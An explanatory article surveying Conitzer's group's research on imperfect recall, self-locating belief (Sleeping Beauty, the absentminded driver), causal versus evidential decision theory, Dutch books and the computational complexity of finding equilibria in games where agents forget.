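# Conitzer's group on imperfect recall, self-locating belief and decisions by agents that forget

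## Agents that forget or cannot tell where they are

In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if at some point in a decision problem it has forgotten something it knew or did earlier, like a traveller who has lost count of the exits he has passed. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, but game theorists mostly neglected imperfect recall for decades afterwards. Two puzzles did much to revive interest in it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes an absentminded driver, and Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) describes a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is. Both characters know all the rules of their situation but cannot tell which point in it they have reached. A self-locating (or *de se*) belief is a belief about who, where or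 when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Philosophers disagree about how such beliefs should respond to evidence.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, published two short philosophy papers on variants of Sleeping Beauty in 2015, while he was at Duke University. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* argues against a popular way of reasoning about such cases, and *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* constructs a set of bets on which agents who follow evidential decision theory are sure to lose money. Both papers predate his research group, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Carnegie Mellon University recruited him to lead in 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists a $500,000 grant, running from 2021 to 2025, to help establish the lab. In *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, a first-person profile published by the Future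 of Life Institute, he describes the lab's goal as a game theory fit for advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on getting them to cooperate.

The group studies forgetting as part of that programme because designers may want an AI agent to forget, or may run copies of it that share no memory. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the lab's research agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), with Conitzer, and the two have also worked on which beliefs go with which decision theory. Emanuel Tewolde is first author of the papers on computation. He wrote *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) with Oesterheld, Conitzer and Paul Goldberg of Oxford, and two later ones with co-authors including Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm.

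### Decision trees and information sets

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. At some branching points the agent picks the branch, and at others chance does, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of the agent's decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every point in the set, because otherwise the agent could use the differences to tell the points apart. The agent must also follow the same rule at every point, because it cannot know which of two rules to apply.

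An agent can be unable to tell two decision points apart without having forgotten anything. Someone who has to call a coin without having seen it, for example, faces two decision points that look alike, one for heads and one for tails. The formal test for forgetting uses a record, for each decision point, of which information sets the agent has visited and which actions it took there. The agent has perfect recall if, within every information set, all the points have the same record. If two points in the same information set have different records, the agent has forgotten something it once knew.

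In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate imperfect recall with a forgetful penalty taker. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she no longer remembers her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. She still knows that this is her second choice, whereas an absentminded agent cannot tell whether it has already been in its present situation. In the game tree, absentmindedness means that two points on the same path belong to the same information set.

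These problems can arise without literal memory loss. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who pictures every intersection perfectly but still cannot work out that he is at the seventeenth. They also revive John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the "agent" is an organisation whose members share one goal, act at different times and cannot easily communicate.

A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each available action at each information set. The agent draws an action anew each time it reaches an information set. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action at each information set. Judging a strategy ex ante means judging it from before the decision problem starts.

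### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that erases the memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Nothing in the room indicates the day. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed Heads? (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

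Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. One of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples has the same structure, and they left the answer open. In their terms, Beauty is absentminded because the three possible wakings form one information set and the Tails path runs through two of them.

Halfers answer 1/2. Beauty's credence in Heads was 1/2 on Sunday, because the coin is fair. She was already certain that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes.

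Thirders answer 1/3, and their quickest argument is to repeat the experiment. A thousand runs would produce about 500 Heads wakings and about 1,000 Tails wakings, so about a third of all wakings are Heads wakings, and Beauty has no reason to think that hers is special. Halfers can accept this arithmetic and still answer 1/2, because Heads comes up in about half of the runs. The two sides disagree about whether Beauty's credence in Heads on waking should match the share of wakings or the share of runs in which the coin lands Heads.

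Elga gave an argument for 1/3 that does not rely on long-run frequencies. It compares, in pairs, the three situations Beauty could be in: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday.

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly alike to her, so she should find them equally likely. Hence the two Tails predicaments deserve equal credence before she learns it, too.
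2. Suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence in Heads would then concern a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and should be 1/2. Hence Heads and Monday deserves the same credence as Tails and Monday.
3. All three credences are therefore equal, and they sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

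Halfers usually reject the second step. David Lewis, replying to Elga in 2001, kept Beauty's credence in Heads at 1/2 on waking. If she splits the other half evenly between the two Tails wakings, learning that it is Monday leaves 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, so her credence in Heads rises to 2/3. This is odd, because the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Double halfers avoid this result by keeping her credence in Heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. But they have to give up the ordinary way of updating, in which ruling out Tuesday removes some of the credence in Tails and none of the credence in Heads.

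The answer 1/3 also has a drawback, since it conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. On Sunday Beauty can be certain that her credence in Heads on Monday will be 1/3, although she will learn nothing new about the world in between and will get the drug only after the first waking. Under the principle, someone in that position should adopt tomorrow's credence today. Elga accepted the conflict and took it as a counterexample to the principle. On his account, the date starts to matter. Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, so an average of the two has to fall below 1/2. Conitzer doubts that thirders violate any version of the principle worth keeping, because Beauty cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, and on a Tuesday after Heads she is asleep. Most published positions favour 1/3, but the dispute continues, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*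 (2026) defends 1/2.

### The absentminded driver

The driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's example has to act, whereas Beauty only has to form a belief. He sits in a bar, planning his trip home. His home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this while he is still in the bar.

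A pure strategy assigns the same action to both exits. The driver gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. To get home, he would have to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, which no pure strategy allows.

Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh draw each time. He turns off at the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

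4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, and there the payoff is 4/3.

| Plan | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at each exit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

This is still poor compared with the 4 someone could get by remembering a single exit, but it is a third more than the best fixed action gives.

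The driver gains from randomizing only if he makes a fresh draw at each exit. If he tossed one coin in the bar and stuck to the result all night, his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1. Separate draws sometimes lead him to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, and the gain comes from these cases.

A lone agent can strictly gain from randomizing only if it is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, prove that without absentmindedness every behavioural strategy has a pure strategy that does at least as well. This is because each path then passes through a given information set at most once. If the agent holds its other choices fixed, its expected payoff changes linearly as it shifts probability from one action to another, so no mix of the two beats the better one. The agent can therefore replace the lottery at each information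 set in turn with the best single action and lose nothing. An agent with perfect recall is never absentminded, so it may be indifferent to randomizing but never strictly gains from it. In the driver's case, the same p applies twice on one path, so the expected payoff contains a p² term and peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that absentmindedness corresponds to higher powers of the agent's probabilities in the expected payoff.

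If the goal were empty, the forgetful penalty taker could plan to choose left twice. Against a goalkeeper she needs to be unpredictable, but if she randomizes separately at each choice, her second choice will often fail to match her first. Tewolde and colleagues show that this game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, that is, no pair of such strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

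### Causal and evidential decision theory

So far the driver has done all his thinking in the bar. When he reaches an exit, he may wonder whether to depart from his plan. To decide, he needs a view on whether changing his action at this exit also changes it at the other one.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses by what the act causes. The driver's choice now has no influence on what he did or will do at the other exit, so he considers changing only this choice and assumes he follows his plan there. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses by what the act indicates. The driver has the same information and reasons at both exits, so his choice now is evidence of his choice at the other, and he considers changing both together.

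The difference is easy to see if the two exits get separate probabilities of continuing, p₁ and p₂. The expected payoff is then 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. An EDT driver compares only cases where p₁ = p₂, which gives the same curve as in the bar. A CDT driver varies one probability and holds the other fixed. Suppose a driver planned always to continue and now considers turning off. On the CDT view, turning off is worth 4 if this is the second exit, since he passed the first one as planned. On the EDT view it is worth 0, because a driver who turns off here would also have turned off at the first exit.

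Each view has an awkward feature. The CDT driver counts on a combination of actions that he might not have been able to choose as a strategy before he set out, a point Tewolde and colleagues make about such deviations in general. The EDT driver treats his present choice as evidence about a choice he may already have made.

EDT and CDT also disagree when the other decision-maker is a copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Against a near-copy, an EDT agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. A CDT agent takes the copy's choice as given, sees that defecting earns 1 more either way, and defects. Philosophers have argued over which theory is right since Robert Nozick set out the conflict in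 1969.

A lone agent faces the question only if it is absentminded, because otherwise no path brings it to the same choice twice. The driver does face it, and he also has to decide how likely it is that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found that if he answers both questions in one natural way, he abandons the plan that was best when he was in the bar.

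## What a forgetful agent should believe and how it should choose

Halfers agree that Beauty's credence in Heads should stay at 1/2, but they disagree about the general rule behind that answer. One popular candidate is the Halfer Rule, which Briggs (2009) contrasted with a rival Thirder Rule in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. Under the Halfer Rule, an agent rules out every possible course of events that her evidence excludes and keeps the old odds among the rest. The number of times her present situation occurs in a course of events doesn't matter, as long as it occurs at least once.

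### The two-coin case

Conitzer tests this rule on a variant of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday, show her the first coin, and then erase her memory of that day. On Tuesday they wake her again and show her the second coin. She cannot tell the coins apart, so she cannot work out the day from the one she sees.

| | HH (1/4) | HT (1/4) | TH (1/4) | TT (1/4) |
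|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | sees Heads | sees Heads | sees Tails | sees Tails |
| Tuesday | sees Heads | sees Tails | sees Heads | sees Tails |
| Do the coins match? | yes | no | no | yes |

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees Heads. On Sunday, her credence that the coins match was 1/2, and the result of one fair coin is no evidence of whether another agrees with it. But under the Halfer Rule she crosses out only TT. The other three cases get 1/3 each, and the coins match only in HH, so her credence drops to 1/3. By symmetry, it also drops to 1/3 if she sees Tails.

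Now the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Only HH and HT remain, so her credence returns to 1/2. She could foresee both changes on Sunday, and she stays awake with her memory intact through the second one. Conitzer considers this a worse breach of the Reflection Principle than any that thirders commit in the original puzzle. A thirder avoids this problem. Two of the four possible Heads wakings are in HH, so her credence is 1/2 throughout.

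Conitzer uses a variant of the experiment to test whether halfers can drop the Halfer Rule and keep their answer to the original puzzle. In the variant, Beauty sleeps through any day whose coin landed Tails, so she wakes twice in HH, once in HT and once in TH. A halfer seems bound to give each case 1/3, because the only reason to favour HH is that it contains more wakings, and that is how thirders reason. But a halfer who accepts 1/3 here has to explain why it is wrong in the first experiment. That means explaining why, on a day when the coin shows Heads, it should matter whether the researchers would have woken her on Tails.

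A halfer can account for the difference between the two experiments by treating the present waking as a random draw from all the actual wakings. In the first experiment, the draw is certain to show Heads in HH but has only an even chance of showing Heads in HT or TH, so the credence in HH rises to 1/2. In the experiment where every waking shows Heads, the three cases stay at 1/3 each. Both answers look sensible, but John Pittard has described a case in which this kind of reasoning gives two people different credences on the same information, and Conitzer notes that a bookmaker could profit from the difference. Lewis's version of halfing has a similar problem, since Beauty's credence in Heads rises predictably on Monday and a bookmaker can exploit the rise. The two-coin case therefore defeats one rule for reaching the answer 1/2, but not the answer itself, though each replacement rule also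 has odd consequences.

### Bets against evidential decision theorists

Bets offer another way to test beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they are certain to lose money. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on Tails. At each waking he sells her another, which costs 10 and pays 20 on Heads. With a credence of 1/2 she considers each bet fair, and slightly better stakes would make her eager to buy. But after Tails she buys the second bet twice, so she loses 5 however the coin lands.

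Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that a halfer escapes if she follows EDT. She assumes that if she buys the second bet now, she buys it at every waking. She would win 10 on Heads and lose 20 on Tails, so she refuses.

Briggs turned this escape into a general argument for pairing beliefs with decision theories. Suppose a bet yields X in a world W (a loss counts as negative), and Beauty wakes N times in that world. A thirder who follows CDT multiplies the probability of the world by N. A halfer who follows EDT leaves the probability alone and multiplies the payoff by N. Either way, Beauty accepts the bet if

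Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0,

where the sum runs over all worlds. The two agents bet alike, and Briggs proved that neither falls for a Dutch book. Halfers still rely on this kind of defence: *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* answers Hitchcock's bets by rejecting CDT for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

The proof assumes, however, that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer's Dutch book drops this assumption. Beauty wakes on both days, and one coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides Tuesday's room. If it lands Grey, the room is grey. If it lands Opposite, the room is black after a white Monday and white after a black one. The bookmaker offers two kinds of bet:

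- Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands Grey.
- Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin lands Opposite.

The four possible sequences of rooms are equally likely, and Beauty's net gains from accepting everything are as follows.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
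|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the Sunday bet, which costs 20 and returns 21 on average. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, both halfers and thirders assign probability 1/3 to each of the three sequences that contain a white room, because each of those sequences contains exactly one. Her credence in Opposite is therefore 2/3. If she follows CDT, she expects the second bet to return 22, less than its price of 24, so she declines.

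If she follows EDT, she also considers what her choice indicates about black rooms. The two situations differ only in colour, so if she buys here she would surely buy there too. On Opposite she would win 9 twice, and on Grey she would lose 24 once. Her expected gain is

(2/3) · 18 − (1/3) · 24 = 4,

so she buys. She reasons in the same way in a black room, and loses 2 for certain.

The second bet is the mistake, because a policy of buying it whenever possible loses 3 on average, judged from Sunday. In the white room, Beauty counts the black-room bets that she would win, but she has already ruled out the only sequence in which she would lose one, because that sequence contains no white room. She therefore judges her black-room choices by a biased sample. The bookmaker does not cheat, since he needs to know only the colour of the room, and Beauty can know his whole scheme in advance.

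Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable for an evidential decision theorist to deny that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choices in black rooms. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The Dutch book only has to work in some case where colour has no influence on Beauty's decisions, and we can stipulate such a case just as easily as we can invent one where separate parts of her brain handle white and black rooms. Conitzer also gives a version without forgetting, in which two Beauties who are psychological twins bet from a joint account. He is more cautious about that version, because it is less clear that a sure loss shared by two agents makes either of them irrational.

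In a third paper from the same year, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer warns against inferring too much about beliefs from payoffs. In one of its games, which has no coin, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she does so once, nothing if twice and 100 if three times. Nobody disputes what she should believe about the day. Yet if she follows CDT and expects her choices at the other two wakings to match each other, pressing Right always looks better by 100, so she ends up with 100 instead of 200. Conitzer then turns to additive games, in which her choices do not affect later wakings and the payoffs from each waking add up. He proves that in these games a thirder who follows CDT always gets the best ex ante payoff, whereas a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. He counts this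 in favour of thirding but does not think it settles the matter.

### Two belief rules, tried on the driver

Most decision problems, including the driver's, are not additive. Oesterheld and Conitzer address the general case in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022), using two belief rules that Piccione and Rubinstein had already defined under other names. Tewolde and colleagues re-proved the paper's main results in 2023.

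Fix a strategy and an information set I. Let P(h) be the probability that an agent following the strategy reaches decision point h. Generalized thirding weights each decision point by how often the agent should expect to visit it:

P(at h, given I) = P(h) / Σ P(h′),

where the sum runs over all points h′ in I. The denominator is the expected number of visits to I, which can exceed 1 if the agent is absentminded.

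Generalized double halving assigns probabilities to complete histories z instead. Histories that never pass through I get zero, and for the others

P(z, given I) = P(z) / P(I),

where P(I) is the probability of visiting I at least once. In Sleeping Beauty the expected number of wakings is 3/2, so the first rule gives Heads (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3. The probability of waking at least once is 1, so the second rule gives 1/2.

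If the driver planned in the bar to continue with probability p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit for certain and the second with probability 2/3, so the expected number of visits is 5/3. Generalized thirding then gives him a credence of 1 / (5/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first exit.

Suppose he follows CDT. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so exiting is worth (2/5) · 4 = 8/5. If he continues at the first exit, following his plan at the second is worth (1/3) · 4 + (2/3) · 1 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth (3/5) · 2 + (2/5) · 1 = 8/5 as well, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

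This is not a coincidence. For any plan p, continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of the payoff curve he studied in the bar, so the two actions are equally good exactly where the curve is flat. The denominator is his expected number of visits.

If the same driver combines thirding with EDT, he runs into the conflict that Piccione and Rubinstein found. He now considers continuing with some new probability q at both exits. From the first exit that is worth 4q − 3q², and from the second 4 − 3q. Weighted by 3/5 and 2/5, the total is

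8/5 + (6/5)q − (9/5)q²,

which peaks at q = 1/3. He would abandon the plan from the bar for one that earns 1 on average instead of 4/3. His error is to count the second exit twice. Thirding already gives extra weight to trips on which he passes both exits, and EDT then credits his choice with its effects at both. The only plan he would stick to is continuing with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19.

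With double halving and EDT the problem disappears. Every trip passes at least one exit, so P(I) = 1 and the probabilities are the same as in the bar. If he switches to q at both exits, his expected payoff is 4q − 3q², and the best q is again 2/3. He never has to decide which exit he is at. With CDT, however, double halving would make him drop his plan. If he splits his credence in each two-exit trip evenly between the exits, he gives the first exit 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so he would continue for certain.

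In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether adjusting an agent's self-locating beliefs can also reconcile CDT with ex ante planning in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor may be simulating the agent.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Each sound pairing yields a test that an agent can apply to its strategy partway through a decision problem. A strategy is a CDT equilibrium if an agent with thirder beliefs cannot gain by changing its action once at any information set it might reach. It is an EDT equilibrium if an agent with double-halving beliefs cannot gain by changing its action probabilities throughout any such information set. In both cases, the agent assumes that it follows the original strategy at all other information sets. The two tests give the same result when there is no absentmindedness.

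Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every ex ante optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium and that every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The first claim follows from the form of double halving. The agent's behaviour at an information set I cannot affect whether it reaches I, so P(I) stays fixed, as do the payoffs of histories that bypass I. The EDT agent therefore maximizes its ex ante payoff over its behaviour at I alone. An ex ante optimal strategy already does this at every information set, because no change can improve it.

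The second step holds because of how small changes affect the payoff. If an agent slightly raises the probability of an action throughout an information set, the first-order effect on its payoff is the sum of the separate effects at each decision point. A CDT agent that uses thirding evaluates the change by that sum, scaled by the expected number of visits. If no change made throughout the information set helps, no small change does, so the CDT agent has no reason to deviate either. CDT equilibria are exactly what optimization theorists call KKT points. An ex ante optimum always exists for a single agent, so both kinds of equilibrium exist.

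Neither step works in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues give a variant of the driver's problem with three identical decision points, in which the agent gets 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, and nothing otherwise. Continuing with probability c at each point gives an expected payoff of 6c²(1 − c). If the agent always exits, continuing just once would still earn nothing, because it would exit at the next point. Always exiting is therefore a CDT equilibrium with a payoff of 0. An EDT agent would notice that continuing with probability 2/3 at every point earns 8/9. It has to consider randomizing to see this, since always continuing also earns nothing.

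For the other step, imagine an agent that chooses A or B twice and has forgotten its first choice when it makes the second. It gets 2 for choosing A both times, 1 for choosing B both times, and 0 if the choices differ. The two choices belong to different information sets. If the agent plans to choose B twice, switching either choice alone would reduce its payoff to 0, so the plan is an EDT equilibrium. But the plan earns only half of what the agent would get by choosing A twice. An agent can use either test to check that it has no reason to abandon a good plan, but not to establish that the plan is good.

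### Where the 2015 objections still apply

Generalized double halving is the Halfer Rule applied to histories. In the two-coin case it gives the very credence of 1/3 that Conitzer had attacked, so how can it guide choice correctly? Suppose that whenever Beauty sees Heads, a bookmaker offers her an even bet that the coins match, with a stake of 1. In HH she would take the bet twice and win 2. In HT and TH she would take it once and lose 1. An EDT agent with double-halving beliefs therefore expects

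(1/3) · 2 − (1/3) · 1 − (1/3) · 1 = 0,

and correctly considers the bet fair, although her credence in a match is only 1/3. The rule works as a set of weights for this one decision theory. It does not follow that 1/3 is what Beauty should believe, and Conitzer's objection to it as a belief stands.

The Dutch book raises a harder problem for the definition of an EDT equilibrium, which treats a choice as evidence only about other choices in the same information set. White and black rooms are different information sets, so in the white room Beauty would value the second bet at (2/3) · 9 − (1/3) · 24 = −2 and decline it. This blocks the Dutch book, but it relies on an assumption that Conitzer called unreasonable in 2015. The assumption is harmless if the aim is to define a workable test for strategies, but it is hard to defend as an account of what Beauty's choice indicates.

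Oesterheld accepts that the favourable result for EDT fails once a choice in one situation is evidence about choices in different but symmetric situations. To repair it, he suggests that an agent should identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with it. White-room and black-room wakings would then count as a single situation, which occurs in all four sequences. Beauty's credence in Opposite would stay at 1/2, and she would value the second bet at (1/2) · 18 − (1/2) · 24 = −3, as she did on Sunday. Oesterheld had reasons for this idea apart from this example. But it covers only perfect correlation, and Conitzer's bets still work if Beauty is merely 99% confident that she would choose alike in both rooms. Oesterheld also doubts that EDT has a good general way to coordinate choices across different observations, because an agent may prefer one strategy after one observation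 and another strategy after the next. He thinks the agent has to judge whole strategies ex ante to get consistent preferences over them.

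## How hard it is to compute a good strategy

A poor plan can pass both equilibrium tests, so an agent has to search for a good one. In the absentminded driver problem, this only requires finding the value of p that maximizes 4p − 3p². Larger problems require maximizing a function of many more variables, which can be extremely hard.

### Strategies as polynomials

The probability that a decision problem ends at a given endpoint is the product of the probabilities of all the actions on the way there. The expected payoff of a strategy μ is therefore

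U(μ) = Σ u(z) · P(z | μ),

where the sum runs over all endpoints z, u(z) is the payoff at z, and P(z | μ) is that product. Chance's probabilities are fixed numbers, so U is a polynomial in the agent's own action probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions the agent makes on any path.

Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial over such probabilities into a decision problem. For example, 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1, becomes a problem with three information sets, and x, y and z are the probabilities of choosing "left" at each. Chance first picks one of the polynomial's two terms with equal probability.

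- For the term 2x²y, the agent chooses twice at the x set and once at the y set. It gets 4 if it chooses left every time.
- For the term −3xyz, it chooses once at each of the three sets. It gets −6 if it chooses left every time.

All other paths have a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is ½ · 4x²y − ½ · 6xyz, which is the original polynomial. Finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials in general.

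A second construction shows how forgetting makes a problem hard. In the logic puzzle 3SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three parts, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and is true if at least one part is. Suppose an agent must set the three variables of a randomly chosen clause, one at a time. The agent knows which variable it is setting, but not which clause was chosen or what it answered before. It gets 1 if its answers make the clause true.

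An agent that could see and remember the clause would win every time. The forgetful agent has to give the same answer for a variable in every clause where it occurs, so it can be sure of winning only if a single assignment makes all the clauses true. Determining whether it can expect a payoff of 1 therefore requires solving the puzzle. The agent is never asked about the same variable twice on any path through the game, so the construction involves no absentmindedness.

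### One causal deviation is a slope

CDT equilibria are easier to find, because they depend only on the slopes of U. If the agent slightly raises the probability of an action a throughout an information set I, the first-order effect on U is the sum of the effects of the one-off deviations that a CDT agent considers at the points in I. Tewolde and colleagues write the relation as

∂U / ∂μ(a | I) = Fr(I) · EU(a | I),

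where Fr(I) is the expected number of visits to I, and EU(a | I) is what a CDT agent with thirder beliefs expects from choosing a this once.

This holds in the driver's case. If he continues with probability c and exits with probability e, then U = 4ce + c². The slope of U is 4e + 2c for continuing and 4c for exiting, and at c = 2/3 both equal 8/3. Dividing by his 5/3 expected visits gives 8/5, the value he computed for each action at the exit.

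At a KKT point, no action at an information set has a steeper slope than the actions the strategy already uses there. Dividing all the slopes by the same number of visits does not change their order, so the agent cannot gain from a single deviation. CDT equilibria are therefore exactly the KKT points, which is the paper's central theorem. An agent can look for one with gradient descent, a standard method that follows slopes step by step (uphill, in this case), and can quickly check a candidate by comparing the available actions one by one. No comparably simple check is known for EDT equilibria, because an EDT agent also has to consider every way of randomizing.

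However, slopes give only local information, and sometimes not enough to tell whether a strategy is a local optimum. In the driver variant with three identical decision points, always exiting passes the CDT test only because the slope there is zero. Continuing with any small probability would earn something, so the strategy is not a local optimum.

### Complexity classes

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the effort of solving them grows with their size. They call a problem easy if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. This section uses five classes.

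- NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes".
- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an x that works against every y?", and most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP.
- PLS contains searches for a solution that no neighbouring solution improves on.
- PPAD contains searches for a fixed point, such as a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game.
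- CLS contains searches for a point where continuous hill-climbing can stop. It consists of exactly the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD.

The results below are for approximate solutions, since an exact equilibrium may require irrational probabilities. The middle column allows only an exponentially small error and requires that many more decimal places add little to the running time. The last column lets the running time grow with 1/error. Tewolde and colleagues collected these results in 2024 and proved the ones for several players and for EDT.

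| Task | Exponentially small error | Polynomially small error |
|---|---|---|
| One player: decide whether a target payoff is achievable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| One player: find an EDT equilibrium, with a fixed number of actions per information set | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
| One player: find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Several players: decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
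| Several players: decide whether an EDT equilibrium exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Several players: find a CDT equilibrium | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The restriction on EDT matters because, if the number of actions can grow with the problem, EDT equilibria are hard to find even with the larger error, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The two existence questions involve distinguishing games that have an exact equilibrium from games that do not have even an approximate one. Both remain Σ₂ᵖ-complete in two-player zero-sum games.

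CDT equilibria are the easiest to find in every setting, and the 2024 paper raises the question of whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Ease of computation is a weak argument for CDT, since its equilibria are easier to find partly because more strategies qualify, including always exiting for a payoff of 0. Finding a CDT equilibrium with a payoff above a given target is again NP-hard.

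### Measuring gains from the start or from the spot

The 2023 paper could place the search for CDT equilibria in CLS only for games with a known lower bound on how often the agent visits any information set it can reach. This restriction came from measuring the gain from a deviation *de se*, as the agent would estimate it when making the decision. A *de se* gain is a slope divided by the expected number of visits, so if visits are very rare, a negligible error in the slope becomes a large error in the gain.

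Suppose an agent with perfect memory takes a wrong turn with probability ε and must then choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. If it plans to take the 0, it loses 1 measured at the point of choice, but only ε measured from the start. In the 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues measure gains from the start (*ex ante*), which removes the division and, with it, the restriction. The agent also no longer needs beliefs for situations that its own strategy rules out.

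They also defend the choice by arguing that a human may care about what happens to her from now on, but the designer of an AI agent or a team should care about overall performance. The drawback is that an approximate equilibrium may contain a bad choice in a situation that rarely arises, because the test gives that situation little weight.

### A game without an equilibrium

A game with one player always has an optimal strategy, though it can be hard to find. A game with several players may have no Nash equilibrium. The standard example is the forgetful penalty shoot-out, in which the shooter's two choices have to match.

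If she favours one side, the goalkeeper should always dive to that side, and then she should switch. If he favours one side, she should shoot to the other, and then he should switch. In an equilibrium, both would therefore have to play each side equally often. But if she tosses a separate coin for each choice, her two choices differ half the time, and her expected payoff is 0. She could earn 1 against a goalkeeper who dives at random by choosing left twice. He would then always dive left, and she should switch again.

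The goalkeeper can hold her to 0 if he knows her strategy, and she can get 1 if she knows his. In a game where one side wins what the other loses, a Nash equilibrium exists only if these two values are equal, so this game has none. It would have one if she could toss a coin before the game and follow it at both choices, but that would require memory she lacks.

Tewolde and colleagues use this game to prove that it is hard to decide whether an equilibrium exists. They let the goalkeeper choose between leaving with a payoff of 0 and playing on. If he plays on, chance sends both players either to the shoot-out or to some other game G. No equilibrium can involve playing on, because the players might then reach the shoot-out, which has no equilibrium. The goalkeeper is content to leave only if the shooter can guarantee herself at least 0 in G. So the combined game has an equilibrium exactly if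 she can, and deciding whether she can is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

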